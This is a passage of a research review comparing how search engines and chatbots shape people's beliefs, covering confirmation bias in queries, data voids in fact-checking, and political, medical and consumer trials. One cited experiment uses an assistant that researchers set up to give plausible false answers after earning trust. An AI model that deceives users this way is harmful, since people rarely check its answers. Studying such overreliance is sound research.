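A *d* of 1.39 is very large. If opinions follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each nuclear energy group, the one who searched for "nuclear energy is good" will hold the more favourable view about 84% of the time. For crime rates on Google, the equivalent figure is 58%.

As in the ranking experiments, these numbers compare groups pushed in opposite directions. For caffeine, a third group used a balanced query that mentioned both benefits and risks. This group averaged 4.43 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.06 after the benefits query and 3.51 after the risks query. Relative to the balanced query, the benefits and risks queries had effects of 0.45 and 0.60, about half the headline figure of 1.08.

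Participants might have treated the assigned query as a hint about what to think. Leung and Urminsky checked this by showing 251 other people the same page of results and telling each of them that it came from a query about caffeine's benefits, its risks or both. Beliefs did not differ between the groups (*p* = 0.52). With about 84 people in each group, the check had a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 or more, so hints cannot explain most of the gap on caffeine. The check is weaker evidence for crime rates, where the whole effect was only 0.29.

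The effect also appeared when people chose the subject. In one experiment, 674 people named a food or drink and wrote their own query, but the researchers' search engine secretly replaced it with the name of the item plus "health benefits" or "health risks". Average beliefs afterwards were 4.30 for "health benefits" and 3.62 for "health risks". The paper gives a *d* of 1.97, which can't be right, because the reported *t*-statistic of 4.51 implies about 0.35. The 1.97 is probably the standard deviation, since dividing the difference between the averages, 0.68, by 1.97 also gives 0.35.

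A single query can even change what people do. Leung and Urminsky assigned 346 students in a Dutch laboratory to search for the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then offered them an energy drink to take home. Among those who had searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks.

### The same queries put to a chatbot

ChatGPT's replies also divided people's beliefs, even though the replies included the opposing view. For instance, a reply about the benefits of caffeine also listed insomnia and a fast heartbeat as risks. Such caveats may explain why the gap in beliefs about nuclear energy was much smaller with ChatGPT than with Google. But they did not reduce the gap on gas prices, and the gap on crime rates was larger with ChatGPT.

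The two sets of results are also hard to compare because the Google users ran a live search and could open any result they liked, while the ChatGPT group read a ready-made reply and could not ask follow-up questions. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to the two tools. The nuclear energy result is therefore suggestive at best, and the results on the other topics give no reason to think that a chatbot is generally less sensitive to a leaning question than a search engine.

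The caffeine figure should not count in ChatGPT's favour either. Leung and Urminsky report a *d* of 0.1 for caffeine and a *p* below 0.001 for all four topics. With about 97 people per group, a *d* of 0.1 would give a *p* of around 0.5, and *p* would fall below 0.001 only if *d* reached about 0.48. One of the two numbers must be wrong, perhaps because a digit is missing from the effect size.

Some tools rewrite the question before they answer it. Leung and Urminsky found that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons", which removed the slant. But Bing did not do this consistently, and opposite queries about caffeine still produced different beliefs.

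### How much this matters in ordinary searching

Assigned queries exaggerate the problem, because most people would not have typed them. A better guide is an experiment in which 751 people rated the health effects of caffeine and wrote a search query. Half then searched with their own query, and the other half searched with "caffeine health benefits and risks".

The reported coefficients imply that a person who started one point more favourable than another ended about 0.69 points more favourable after using their own query, and 0.55 points more favourable after using a shared, balanced query. The balanced query therefore reduced the persistence of prior beliefs by about a fifth. Leung and Urminsky estimated that the rated direction of people's own queries accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.69, or about 7%. Rating queries by hand is crude and will miss some of their lean, so the true share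 may lie between 7% and a fifth.

People therefore kept most of their prior beliefs after searching, whichever search terms they used. *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior*, a 2021 experiment, likewise found that participants did not change their prior beliefs much during a search task. Slechten and colleagues changed the order of Google results and found that users still steered themselves towards information that maintained their beliefs.

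### Giving people broader results

Searching again does not seem to solve the problem. When Leung and Urminsky prompted people to run a second caffeine search, final beliefs correlated at 0.73 with initial ones, compared with 0.58 after a single search. The study had only 130 participants and the difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the second search corrected people's beliefs. Asking people beforehand how the opposite query might have changed their minds worked better, roughly halving the gap between the benefits and risks groups from 1.67 to 0.87 points.

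The researchers then changed the search results instead of trying to change the user, with a search engine that accepted any query but could show results for a broader one. In a study of whether thinking abilities decline with age, 770 people saw either the results for their own query or a mixture covering both sides. Average beliefs about older people's abilities were 3.28 with their own results and 3.88 with the mixture, a standardized difference (*d*) of about 0.42. In a smaller study about caffeine, alternating the user's own results with those for a balanced query raised the average belief from 4.22 to 4.72.

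A chatbot version of the experiment produced a similar effect. All 793 participants asked ChatGPT their own question about age and mental abilities. Half received a narrow reply, for which ChatGPT was told to be relevant and accurate, and half received a broad reply, for which it was told to cover several perspectives. Both replies were limited to about 250 words. Beliefs averaged 3.40 after the narrow reply and 3.98 after the broad one, a *d* of about 0.39. The breadth of a tool's answers can therefore matter about as much for a chatbot as for a search engine, and the results of a trial that compares the two will partly depend on how each is set up.

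People in both the search and the chatbot experiments rated the broader answers no less useful or relevant than the narrow ones. This is encouraging for designers, who might otherwise expect users to dislike results they hadn't asked for.

These experiments are weaker evidence that breadth makes people better informed. They compared average opinions afterwards, and a more favourable view of ageing or caffeine is not necessarily more accurate. The averages also fit poorly with the idea of separate echo chambers. In one caffeine study, people who saw results for their own queries ended up with roughly as negative a view of caffeine as people who saw results for "caffeine health risks". Ordinary queries apparently pushed the whole group in one direction, rather than pushing believers and doubters further apart.

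Leung and Urminsky expect the effect only when people's beliefs shape their queries, the tool's results depend on the wording, and people's opinions are open to change. Broader results would not help someone looking for the opening hours of the Eiffel Tower. Where misinformation is common, they could do harm by showing more of it to people who had asked a sensible question.

### Searching to check a false news story

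Advice on spotting misinformation often includes looking a story up. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this advice in five experiments between late 2019 and late 2021. They sent participants the most popular recent articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites, usually within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and the study classified each one as either true or false/misleading based on their most common verdict.

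The first experiment instructed one group to search for evidence before rating the articles and gave another group no such instruction. Searching raised the share of false articles that people rated as true by 5.7 percentage points, or 19%, which implies a starting share of about 30%. In the next three experiments, the same people rated an article before and after searching, and the fifth used separate groups again. The last column of the table subtracts the effect on false articles from the effect on true ones, so a positive number means that searching helped people tell them apart.

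| Experiment | Effect on rating false articles as true (points) | Effect on rating true articles as true (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, fresh articles | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. Same people before and after, fresh articles | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) | −5.0 |
| 3. Same people, articles months old | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. Same people, articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) | −3.7 |
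| 5. Separate groups, Google only | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

The second experiment shows the direction of the changes most clearly. After searching, 17.6% of people who had correctly judged an article to be false switched to calling it true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to calling it false.

Searching thus made people more willing to believe almost anything they looked up. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*, which reports companion experiments, also found that encouraging people to search raised belief in both false and true news. Whether searching makes someone better informed therefore depends on how much of what they check is true. It produces more correct judgements than new errors if over 44% of the articles a person checks are true, based on the effects from the first experiment, or over 77%, based on those from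 the second. Most news that people read is true, but they presumably look up the stories that seem doubtful.

Searching increased belief in true news mainly for articles from obscure sources. In the first experiment, belief rose by 10.5 points for true articles from low-quality sites and 4.5 points for those from mainstream sites. Readers already believed most of the mainstream articles, so belief in them had less room to rise.

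Each experiment has a weakness. The second, third and fourth had no group that rated the articles twice without searching, so some of the change may come from answering the same question again. In the fifth, 62% of the search group dropped out, compared with 20% of the other group, apparently because the search group's browser plug-in was awkward to use. The first is the cleanest, but its effect was modest (*p* = 0.037) and was not significant on a seven-point scale. The instructions may also have contributed to the increase in belief, since they told people who found no trusted evidence to use the most relevant evidence from any source, but Aslett and colleagues later varied the wording and found similar effects. Because the weaknesses differ and all five results are in the same direction, the increase is probably real.

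A more fundamental doubt is whether all the articles labeled false were false. The fact-checkers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The search effect was weaker for the articles they most agreed were false. When Aslett and colleagues kept only articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker switched sides, the effect had the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. Searching seems to mislead people most about contestable stories, where a reader who disagrees with most fact-checkers is not always clearly wrong.

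### Data voids

Aslett and colleagues explain their results with data voids, queries for which a search engine has few reliable pages to return. False stories easily create such queries because low-quality publishers coin distinctive phrases that mainstream outlets do not use. These publishers also often reprint each other's stories, so one false report can look like several independent ones. Fact-checks may take weeks to appear, and most false stories never get one.

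The fifth experiment recorded the search results Google showed people. The researchers counted a source as unreliable if NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites, scored it below 60 out of 100. At least one unreliable source appeared in the results for 38% of people who searched about false articles, compared with 15% for true ones.

The wording of a query made a large difference to whether it returned an unreliable source. About 9% of queries repeated the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned an unreliable source, compared with 21% of other queries. The gap was partly due to Google returning the original article, but with that article excluded the figures were still 57% and 18%. One false story warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the queries that included that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable source, while none of those that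 used "famine" without "engineered" before it did. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in the headline.

People whose results included at least 10% unreliable news sources were more likely to believe a false article than people who had not searched (*d* = 0.29). Those who saw only highly rated sources were about as likely to believe it as people who had not searched (*d* = 0.01). This fits the explanation that unreliable results increase belief in false articles, but does not prove it, because people's own queries affected the quality of their results, and those who paste headlines as queries may be more credulous to begin with.

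*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 765 of the queries about false articles. Searches that ended in a correct judgement involved more queries on average (1.82 against 1.53), and later queries tended to return better sources. When people ended up believing the article, their queries had overlapped heavily with its headline throughout the search. Elsweiler and colleagues conclude that how people search matters more than whether they do, but they analysed only people who searched, so their data cannot show how much searching itself matters. The link between copying the headline's words and getting poor results is still consistent with the "engineered famine" example.

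Data voids can also close over time. More than two years after the original experiment, Elsweiler and colleagues had a language model write new queries about the same false articles. The results had an average NewsGuard score of around 94 or 95, whichever part of the article the model had read, compared with 87 for correct judgements and 83 for incorrect ones in the original experiment. The researchers suspect that publishers had removed some of the false articles and that search engines had demoted others. The new queries were also run on a different search engine, Bing, so age may not explain the whole improvement. A trial that uses old misinformation may therefore give its search arm much better pages than people could find when the story was new.

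Severe voids are probably uncommon across all queries. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media. Google placed a warning about unreliable results on 0.021% of them in October 2023 and 0.015% in March 2024. By September 2024 the warning had vanished, although the average quality of the results had barely changed. The researchers also trained a model to recognise results pages like those Google had marked. It classified between 0.44% and 1.16% of all results pages as low-quality voids, 29 to 58 times as many as carried the warning.

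These percentages are not directly comparable with the 38% from the browser records, which counted any page with at least one unreliable source. But they suggest that the danger is concentrated in particular kinds of query. Someone who pastes in the headline of a fabricated story may well encounter a data void, which almost never happens to someone looking up a doctor's opening hours.

### When searching corrects a false belief

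Experiments in Japan found the opposite of Aslett's result. Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021), in *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, asked people to check the claim that Zainichi Koreans, long-term Korean residents of Japan, make up more than 20% of welfare recipients. The true figure is about 1.7%. A placebo group researched an unrelated claim about online shopping problems. Afterwards, 37.9% of the placebo group believed the welfare claim, compared with 25.6% of those who had researched it.

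Searching reduced belief most among the people most inclined to believe the claim. It cut belief from about 50% to 26% among participants who felt coldly towards South Korea, while belief stayed at around 24% among those with warmer feelings. A second experiment with 2,189 people also found an overall reduction, but it was 6.9 points rather than the original 12.3. Telling people to look for information they would find agreeable produced a larger drop of 14.7 points. That instruction may not have worked as intended, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that searchers simply find what they want.

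However, searching also made people feel slightly colder towards the group that the claim maligned. Warmth towards Zainichi Koreans fell by three or four points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and by a similar amount in the second. Most participants named a neutral, factual website as their most informative source, but more chose a hostile site than a friendly one. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that reading many accusations leaves an impression that remains after the claim is corrected. Ten minutes of searching can thus make beliefs more accurate but opinions of the group worse, so measuring only one of these outcomes in a search arm would give a misleading picture of what search does.

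Search helped in Japan but misled people in the American experiments. The most plausible explanation is that searchers in Japan were more likely to find a reliable page that addressed the specific claim in the words they typed. The welfare claim tested there contains a number that official statistics contradict, and people can look it up in ordinary words. The American articles were often new, ambiguous or full of their own vocabulary. Age alone does not explain the difference, since searching still raised belief in false articles months after publication. The prominence of the topic does not explain it either, because the effect was just as large for COVID-19. However, the experiments used different tasks in different countries, and the Japanese ones tested only one false claim.

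In *Online search is more likely to lead youth to validate true news* (2023), Bouleimen, Luceri and colleagues found a related asymmetry among 183 students in Italy and Switzerland. The students rated three true stories, such as one about prison guards who tormented inmates with the song "Baby Shark", and three false ones. They rated the true stories as likely about 19% of the time before searching and about 88% of the time afterwards, while their ratings of the false stories did not change significantly. The exact numbers deserve little weight because the study had no comparison group and, on average, only 39% of students searched when invited. But the pattern makes sense, because a real event usually leaves reports that a search can find, whereas an event that never happened may leave nothing except the false story itself.

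Search is therefore most useful for confirming things that happened and checking facts that reliable sites state plainly. This may be why it improved the accuracy of political beliefs in the British trial by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues. Search is least useful for a new or disputed story that only unreliable sites have covered, so the choice of test claims can determine whether a chatbot looks better than search.

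### Attempts to teach better searching

Elsweiler and colleagues tried to improve people's queries by giving 200 participants either one of four search tips or no tip, then asking them to check a false article that was only a few days old. The tips did not significantly improve the quality of the search results. Of those told to read all the search results before writing a query, 77.8% identified the article as false, compared with 60.0% of those given no tip. But the researchers had not planned to test this difference, each group had only about 40 people, and people given the other three tips did slightly worse than those given none. The experiment also lacked a group that did not search, so it cannot confirm or refute Aslett's main result.

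A larger German trial from 2026, *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, tested two kinds of training on 2,666 adults. One taught lateral reading, or leaving a site to find out what others say about it, and the other taught people to search for the specific claim. Both slightly improved people's ability to tell credible from unreliable information, although some of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. Two weeks later, this ability had improved in all groups. Training may therefore make searching a little safer.

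Giving people the answer works much better. In *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025) showed 662 Americans 18 news items and gave some participants a button that revealed whether an item was true. Accuracy was 54% without the button and 72% with it. People used the button on about 40% of the items. If they got all of those right and judged the rest as well as the group without a button, they would score 72%, so the verdicts apparently improved accuracy only on the items people checked.

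## Whether chatbot users end up with truer beliefs than search users

Like the fact-checking button in that experiment, a chatbot gives people an answer instead of a list of pages, but unlike the button, it is sometimes wrong. In most trials so far, chatbot users and search users have ended up about equally accurate. The exceptions are mainly cases where the model gave wrong answers or people struggled to get right answers from it.

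### The UK AI Security Institute trial

In a 2024 survey by Luettgau and colleagues, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, said they had used a chatbot to find information relevant to their vote. Such self-reports depend on the question, since only 9% of the same respondents had named chatbots among their sources on politics. The abstract refers to the week before the election, but the questionnaire asked about the previous four weeks. Even 9% of the electorate would be more than four million people.

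The trial used separate participants, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Of the 2,858 participants in the whole series of experiments, 1,147 took part in the main comparison of chatbots with search. The rest tested chatbots that had been instructed to persuade or flatter, and they also ended up better informed.

The trial covered climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. The researchers prepared eight true and eight false statements for each topic, taking the true ones from reports by British think tanks of differing political leanings. One true statement was that Britain's ten warmest years on record had all come since 2002, and a false one was that the prison population had tripled in ten years.

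Participants rated their agreement with the statements from 1 to 7, researched two randomly chosen topics, and then rated the statements again. The study randomly assigned them to use either a search engine without AI features or one of three chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral.

The two topics that people did not research served as a baseline. Agreement with true statements rose and agreement with false ones fell, especially on the topics people had researched, so a tie between the tools would not mean that people learned nothing from them. Research improved accuracy by 0.26, and the improvement was 0.02 larger with a chatbot than with search (credible interval −0.09 to 0.13). These numbers are coefficients from a statistical model for ordered ratings, not points on the seven-point scale, so they are easiest to interpret by comparing them with one another.

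According to the UK AI Security Institute, chatbots and search performed alike on all four topics. Few people dropped out (5.86% of the chatbot group and 7.34% of the search group), so dropouts are unlikely to have distorted the comparison. Chatbot users spent an average of 17.94 minutes on their research, about 9% less than the 19.82 minutes search users spent.

### Why the trial does not establish equivalence

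The paper's title claims that chatbots increase political knowledge "as effectively as" search, but the trial is inconclusive under the rule that Harms and Lakens describe. The credible interval extends beyond both ends of the region of practical equivalence, which Luettgau and colleagues set at −0.05 to 0.05.

The next table shows the results consistent with the interval, assuming that the research effect of 0.26 is the average of the gains in the two groups.

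| Difference between chatbot and search | Gain with chatbot | Gain with search | Chatbot gain relative to search gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.09 (lower end of interval) | 0.215 | 0.305 | 30% smaller |
| 0.02 (best estimate) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 8% larger |
| 0.13 (upper end of interval) | 0.325 | 0.195 | 67% larger |

The upper end of the interval is half the size of the whole research effect. The region of practical equivalence is also quite wide by this standard, since a difference of −0.05 would count as zero even though it would mean that chatbot users gained about 18% less than search users.

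A larger trial could settle the question. The interval extends 0.11 to either side of the estimate, and quadrupling the number of participants would halve its width. Fitting the interval inside the region would take about 5,600 people if the estimate were exactly zero, and roughly 15,000 if it stayed at 0.02. Luettgau and colleagues did not calculate the required sample size in advance but chose one similar to those of related studies.

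The trial was prompted by the fear that chatbots would misinform voters. Even at the unfavourable end of the interval, chatbot users would have gained about 0.21 from their research. This is good evidence that the chatbots informed people about these topics, but much weaker evidence that they did so exactly as well as search. The revised abstract still reports that the two tools increase knowledge to the same extent, but limits the claim to task-directed conversations about specific political topics.

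Some statements also had doubtful labels. The trial counted it as true that renewables already provide 50% of Britain's energy, but they provide around half of its electricity, which is only part of its energy use. The statement that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates was counted as false, although some researchers have claimed that. A participant who learned the facts about either statement would have lost accuracy on the test. If a tenth of the statements were mislabelled, and people learned equally about all of them, the measured gains would be only 80% of the real ones. Any difference between the tools would also look 20% smaller than it was.

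Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, avoided this problem by not scoring truth. They asked 194 people to research a debated topic, such as school uniforms, with either a search engine or a chatbot running GPT-5 mini, then counted the new arguments each person could list. The two groups did not differ significantly. But someone can list many arguments and still believe false things, so this result is at most indirect evidence about accuracy.

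The British participants were probably better than average at using chatbots. Across the experiments, 45% used one at least weekly and only 6% had never used one. More than half were 35 or younger, and fewer than 3% were over 65, compared with almost 23% aged 65 or above in the weighted national survey. But the models are now old, and Luettgau and colleagues note that they did not test chatbots that can search the web.

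### Two comparisons with a no-help group

Taylor and Richey similarly found a near-tie between ChatGPT and Google in the United States. Their two samples were nationally representative, which makes it less likely that the British result depended on unusually experienced users.

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports an experiment in three countries that gave participants a chatbot, a set of links, a static text or no help. The main outcome was discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Compared with no help, the chatbot improved discernment by a *d* of 0.097 (*p* = 0.023). The effects of the static text (0.042) and the links (0.019) were not statistically significant.

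The chatbot may well have been better than the links, but the experiment can't rule out a tie. The gap between them is 0.078, and if the groups were of similar size, the reported statistics imply that the interval around it runs from about −0.01 to 0.16. All three kinds of help reduced people's willingness to share false claims by almost the same amount (*d* between −0.109 and −0.122). A set of links is only a rough stand-in for search, where people choose their own queries.

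### What happens when the model is wrong

A simple formula helps to explain when chatbot users will do as well as search users. Let *e* be the share of questions that the model tends to get wrong. Let *r* be the share of users who end up with the right answer on the other questions, and *w* the share who end up with the right answer on the questions the model tends to get wrong. The accuracy of chatbot users is then

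A = (1 − e) × r + e × w.

Chatbots do better than search when the average accuracy of chatbot users, A, is higher than that of search users, S. The result depends heavily on how often the model errs and how many users recover from its errors.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, measured all of these quantities except *e*, which they controlled. They asked 90 Americans to choose the better of two SUVs for a delivery business, based on the ratio of cargo space to length. Participants did this five times, using either a search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. The tool answered each query separately and could not hold a conversation.

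The first four comparisons were routine. Participants chose correctly 95.3% of the time with the GPT-3.5 tool and 92.3% with search, a difference that was not statistically significant. They took about 1.6 minutes per choice with the tool and 3.4 with search. The fifth comparison included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the model often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that comparison, participants chose correctly 47% of the time with the tool and 93% with search.

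With these numbers, the tool's small advantage on routine questions disappears once the model tends to get about 6% of questions wrong. The exact threshold means little because the advantage might have been due to chance, but the calculation illustrates how few errors it takes to cancel a small advantage when users don't catch them.

The 47% figure also overstates how often people recovered from a wrong answer. Participants who answered correctly did so mainly because the wording of their query produced a correct reply. Of the 30 people who asked only one question about the 4Runner, 23 received a wrong answer and all of them accepted it. Nobody who saw a wrong figure for a particular measurement asked about that measurement again, even though the figure was implausibly small for such a large vehicle.

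Warning people about uncertain figures helped considerably. In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured measurements red when the model had assigned them a low probability. Accuracy on the difficult comparison was 26% without colours, 53% with red marks alone, and 58% when green also marked the more certain figures. People who saw red marks were more likely to ask again. However, the researchers had made the model err only on the first query, so asking again helped more than it usually would.

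GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and current chatbots would rarely make this mistake, but people still fail to check chatbots' answers. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) gave 917 people questions about 18 online videos on the Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the Titan submersible. Some participants had only the videos, while others also had an assistant running Gemini 3 Flash that could analyse them. The baseline is therefore unaided viewing rather than search, but the study is still informative about checking because the evidence was one click away.

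A helpful assistant raised accuracy by 27 to 35 percentage points on questions where people had not watched the relevant part of the video, and by 3 to 7 points where they had. One group's assistant was helpful for two rounds, then gave plausible false answers in the third. Accuracy then fell to about 20% among people who had not watched the relevant part, compared with roughly 50% in the group without AI. Among those who had watched it, accuracy was only 5 to 9 points lower than without AI.

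Watching the video seems to have protected people, but they chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful and harder to fool anyway. Few people asked the assistant and then checked its answer against the video. For short videos, the share was 7.9% with the helpful assistant and 15.7% with the deceiving one. For long videos, it was 9.9% and 13.8%. The higher shares with the deceiving assistant suggest some participants became suspicious. But most had just seen the assistant answer well for two rounds, and Møller and colleagues stress that their result reflects the trust this earned as well as the deception.

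People also neglect to check a chatbot's answers when they have a search engine available. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six obscure multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were correct. Participants could open any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none, depending largely on how much they already trusted chatbots.

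In this study, participants who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. Participants chose what to consult, so this doesn't show that a second chatbot is the better check, but it is a reason not to assume that using a search engine alongside a chatbot will correct the chatbot's mistakes. Yazan and colleagues also describe an experiment by Si and colleagues (2024) in which people checked claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or passages from Wikipedia. Average accuracy was similar, but the people using ChatGPT did worse on the claims it got wrong. Spatharioti and colleagues found the same weakness with cars, and average accuracy can hide it.

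### A medical trial that chatbots lost

The formula assumes that a model able to answer a question correctly will give users that answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found that this assumption often fails when people have to describe the problem themselves. They gave 1,298 British adults everyday medical scenarios and asked what kind of care the patient needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions might be relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

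Participants were randomly assigned to one of three models or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually that of the National Health Service. The trial therefore compares chatbots with people's usual mixture of search, familiar sites and their own knowledge.

The control group's odds of naming at least one relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Fewer than 34.5% of chatbot users' answers included a relevant condition, which implies roughly 45% to 48% for the control group. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care. Overall, people chose the right level of care 43% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

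The models did far better than these results suggest when the researchers gave them the full scenarios, naming a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Information was lost at two points. First, people left out important details. In 16 of 30 closely examined conversations, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned further symptoms. Second, people did not pick out the right suggestions. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but at most half as many final answers included one. The models typically suggested about two conditions, and only 34% of their suggestions were relevant.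 The conditions that people finally listed were hardly better, at 39%.

Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Someone who reads an official page about headaches sees the warning signs listed there, including ones they hadn't thought to mention, without having to explain their case to anyone. This may be why the control group did better, though the trial did not test it. The scoring may also have helped the control group, because an answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favours people who list more conditions.

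Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are several generations old. They accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests but doubt that this would necessarily help users. Their doubt is reasonable, because the models could already produce most of the answers. A chatbot that asked better questions might close much of the gap, because in seven of those 16 conversations the user supplied more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to the model.

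Answering this would take another trial with real people. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the models named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did. The models' scores for individual scenarios also had no relationship to the human participants' scores.

The British political trial avoided most of these difficulties. Someone who wants to know about prison numbers can just ask, without working out which personal details the model needs. A question that people can state fully in one sentence is therefore an easy test for a chatbot in comparisons with search.

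### Old facts and fresh falsehoods

Search users in Britain became less likely to believe false statements, which seems to conflict with the experiments by Aslett and colleagues described above, in which searching made Americans more likely to believe false news. The most likely explanation is that participants in the two studies were asked to look for different things.

The British statements concerned long-running policy questions that think tanks, newspapers and government agencies had written about for years, so a search in ordinary words would find good pages. Participants also researched a broad topic and had no false article whose headline they could copy into the search box. Data voids would therefore have been rare. The same conditions suited the chatbots. They could not search the web, but their training data probably contained many of these facts.

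Recent claims are harder to check with either tool. A chatbot without web access has no information about last week's events, and one with web access may find the same unreliable pages as a person searching. In August 2025, NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested the ten largest chatbots on false claims in the news. They repeated the claims 35% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. The rate ranged from 10% for Claude to almost 57% for Inflection's chatbot, and was 40% for ChatGPT. A trial using these claims could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which chatbot it used.

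Web access had removed one safeguard, the chatbots' refusal to answer some questions. They had declined 31% of the questions a year earlier, but by August 2025 they answered all of them. Six of the ten chatbots repeated as fact an invented story that a Moldovan politician had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The story came from a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites, which had created something close to a data void for chatbots.

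Chatbots did better than search engines in a more recent test. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Every chatbot pointed out the false premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time and were less likely than search engines to leave a story unchallenged.

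The two tests used different questions, stories and chatbots, so the change from 35% of false claims repeated in 2025 to at most about 25% in 2026 may not be a trend. A reply that fails to debunk a story also does not necessarily repeat it. Both tests examined what the tools displayed, not what people believed afterwards.

Evidence on beliefs about current news is thinner, and less favourable to chatbots. Jaidka and Furniturewala's *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* compared the articles that GPT-4o and Google News retrieved across 80,640 political queries covering 11 countries, and found GPT-4o's results less relevant and more controversial. The study then randomly assigned 922 people in the United States and India to four ways of retrieving news. GPT-4o users reported learning more but were worse at recognising misinformation, particularly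 when they used it as a chatbot. The loss of accuracy was greater among participants who were not men.

This fits the formula, because a tool that retrieves worse material will give more wrong or misleading answers, and users who feel well informed have little reason to check them. However, the result covers only GPT-4o's news retrieval at one time, and the NPR test suggests that chatbots have since become better at handling false stories. By contrast, Ash and colleagues' Californian voter-guide chatbot drew on reliable material and improved people's answers.

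The American experiments give a rough idea of how a chatbot might compare with search on recent false news. In the first experiment, searching raised the share of false articles that people believed from about 30% to 36%. Suppose people believed whatever a chatbot told them. If it repeated 35% of false claims, they would do about as well as with search and slightly worse than with no research. If it debunked three-quarters of false claims, they would believe at most 25%, which is better than both. A chatbot would not have to be especially good to match search, because searching made people less accurate.

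This calculation mixes different stories and ignores that people often keep their own opinions. It also covers only false claims. A chatbot that cast doubt on every surprising story would do very well in both NewsGuard tests, yet it would leave people sceptical of true news. Searching had also increased belief in true articles, so a fair trial would have to ask chatbot users and search users about new stories, both true and false.

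## Confidence and depth of understanding after chat and after search

Two groups can hold equally accurate beliefs, as in the British political trial, but differ in how sure they are of their answers and how well they understand them. Certainty matters because someone who feels certain of a wrong belief probably won't check it before acting on it, as a less certain person might.

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. For example, 90% of the answers they give with 90% confidence should be correct. Suppose three groups each answer 100 open questions after some research, and each gets 60 right. Everyone then checks any answer they are less than 70% sure of, and checking always reveals any error.

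| Invented group | Confidence in answers | Average confidence minus accuracy | Answers checked | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of everything | 60% on all 100 | 0 points | 100 | 40 of 40 |
| Sure of everything | 90% on all 100 | +30 points | 0 | 0 of 40 |
| Sure of some answers | 90% on 50 (45 right), 30% on 50 (15 right) | 0 points | 50 | 35 of 40 |

A thorough trial would record how sure people are of each answer, because accuracy and average confidence are not enough. All three groups would get the same score on an accuracy test, although the second never finds any of its mistakes. The first and third groups both average 60% confidence, but only the third can tell its better answers from its worse ones. Most of the available evidence relies on rougher measures, such as how certain people feel after finishing their research.

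### Advice written after chatting and after searching

In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) tested whether people learn less deeply from a chatbot's summary than from web links. They theorize that searchers gain deeper knowledge because they have to find, interpret and combine sources themselves. A summary spares people this work, so they may learn less even if it contains the same facts.

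In seven experiments with 10,462 participants, most participants researched a practical topic and then wrote advice for a friend. In the first experiment, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT for as long as they liked to learn how to plant a vegetable garden.

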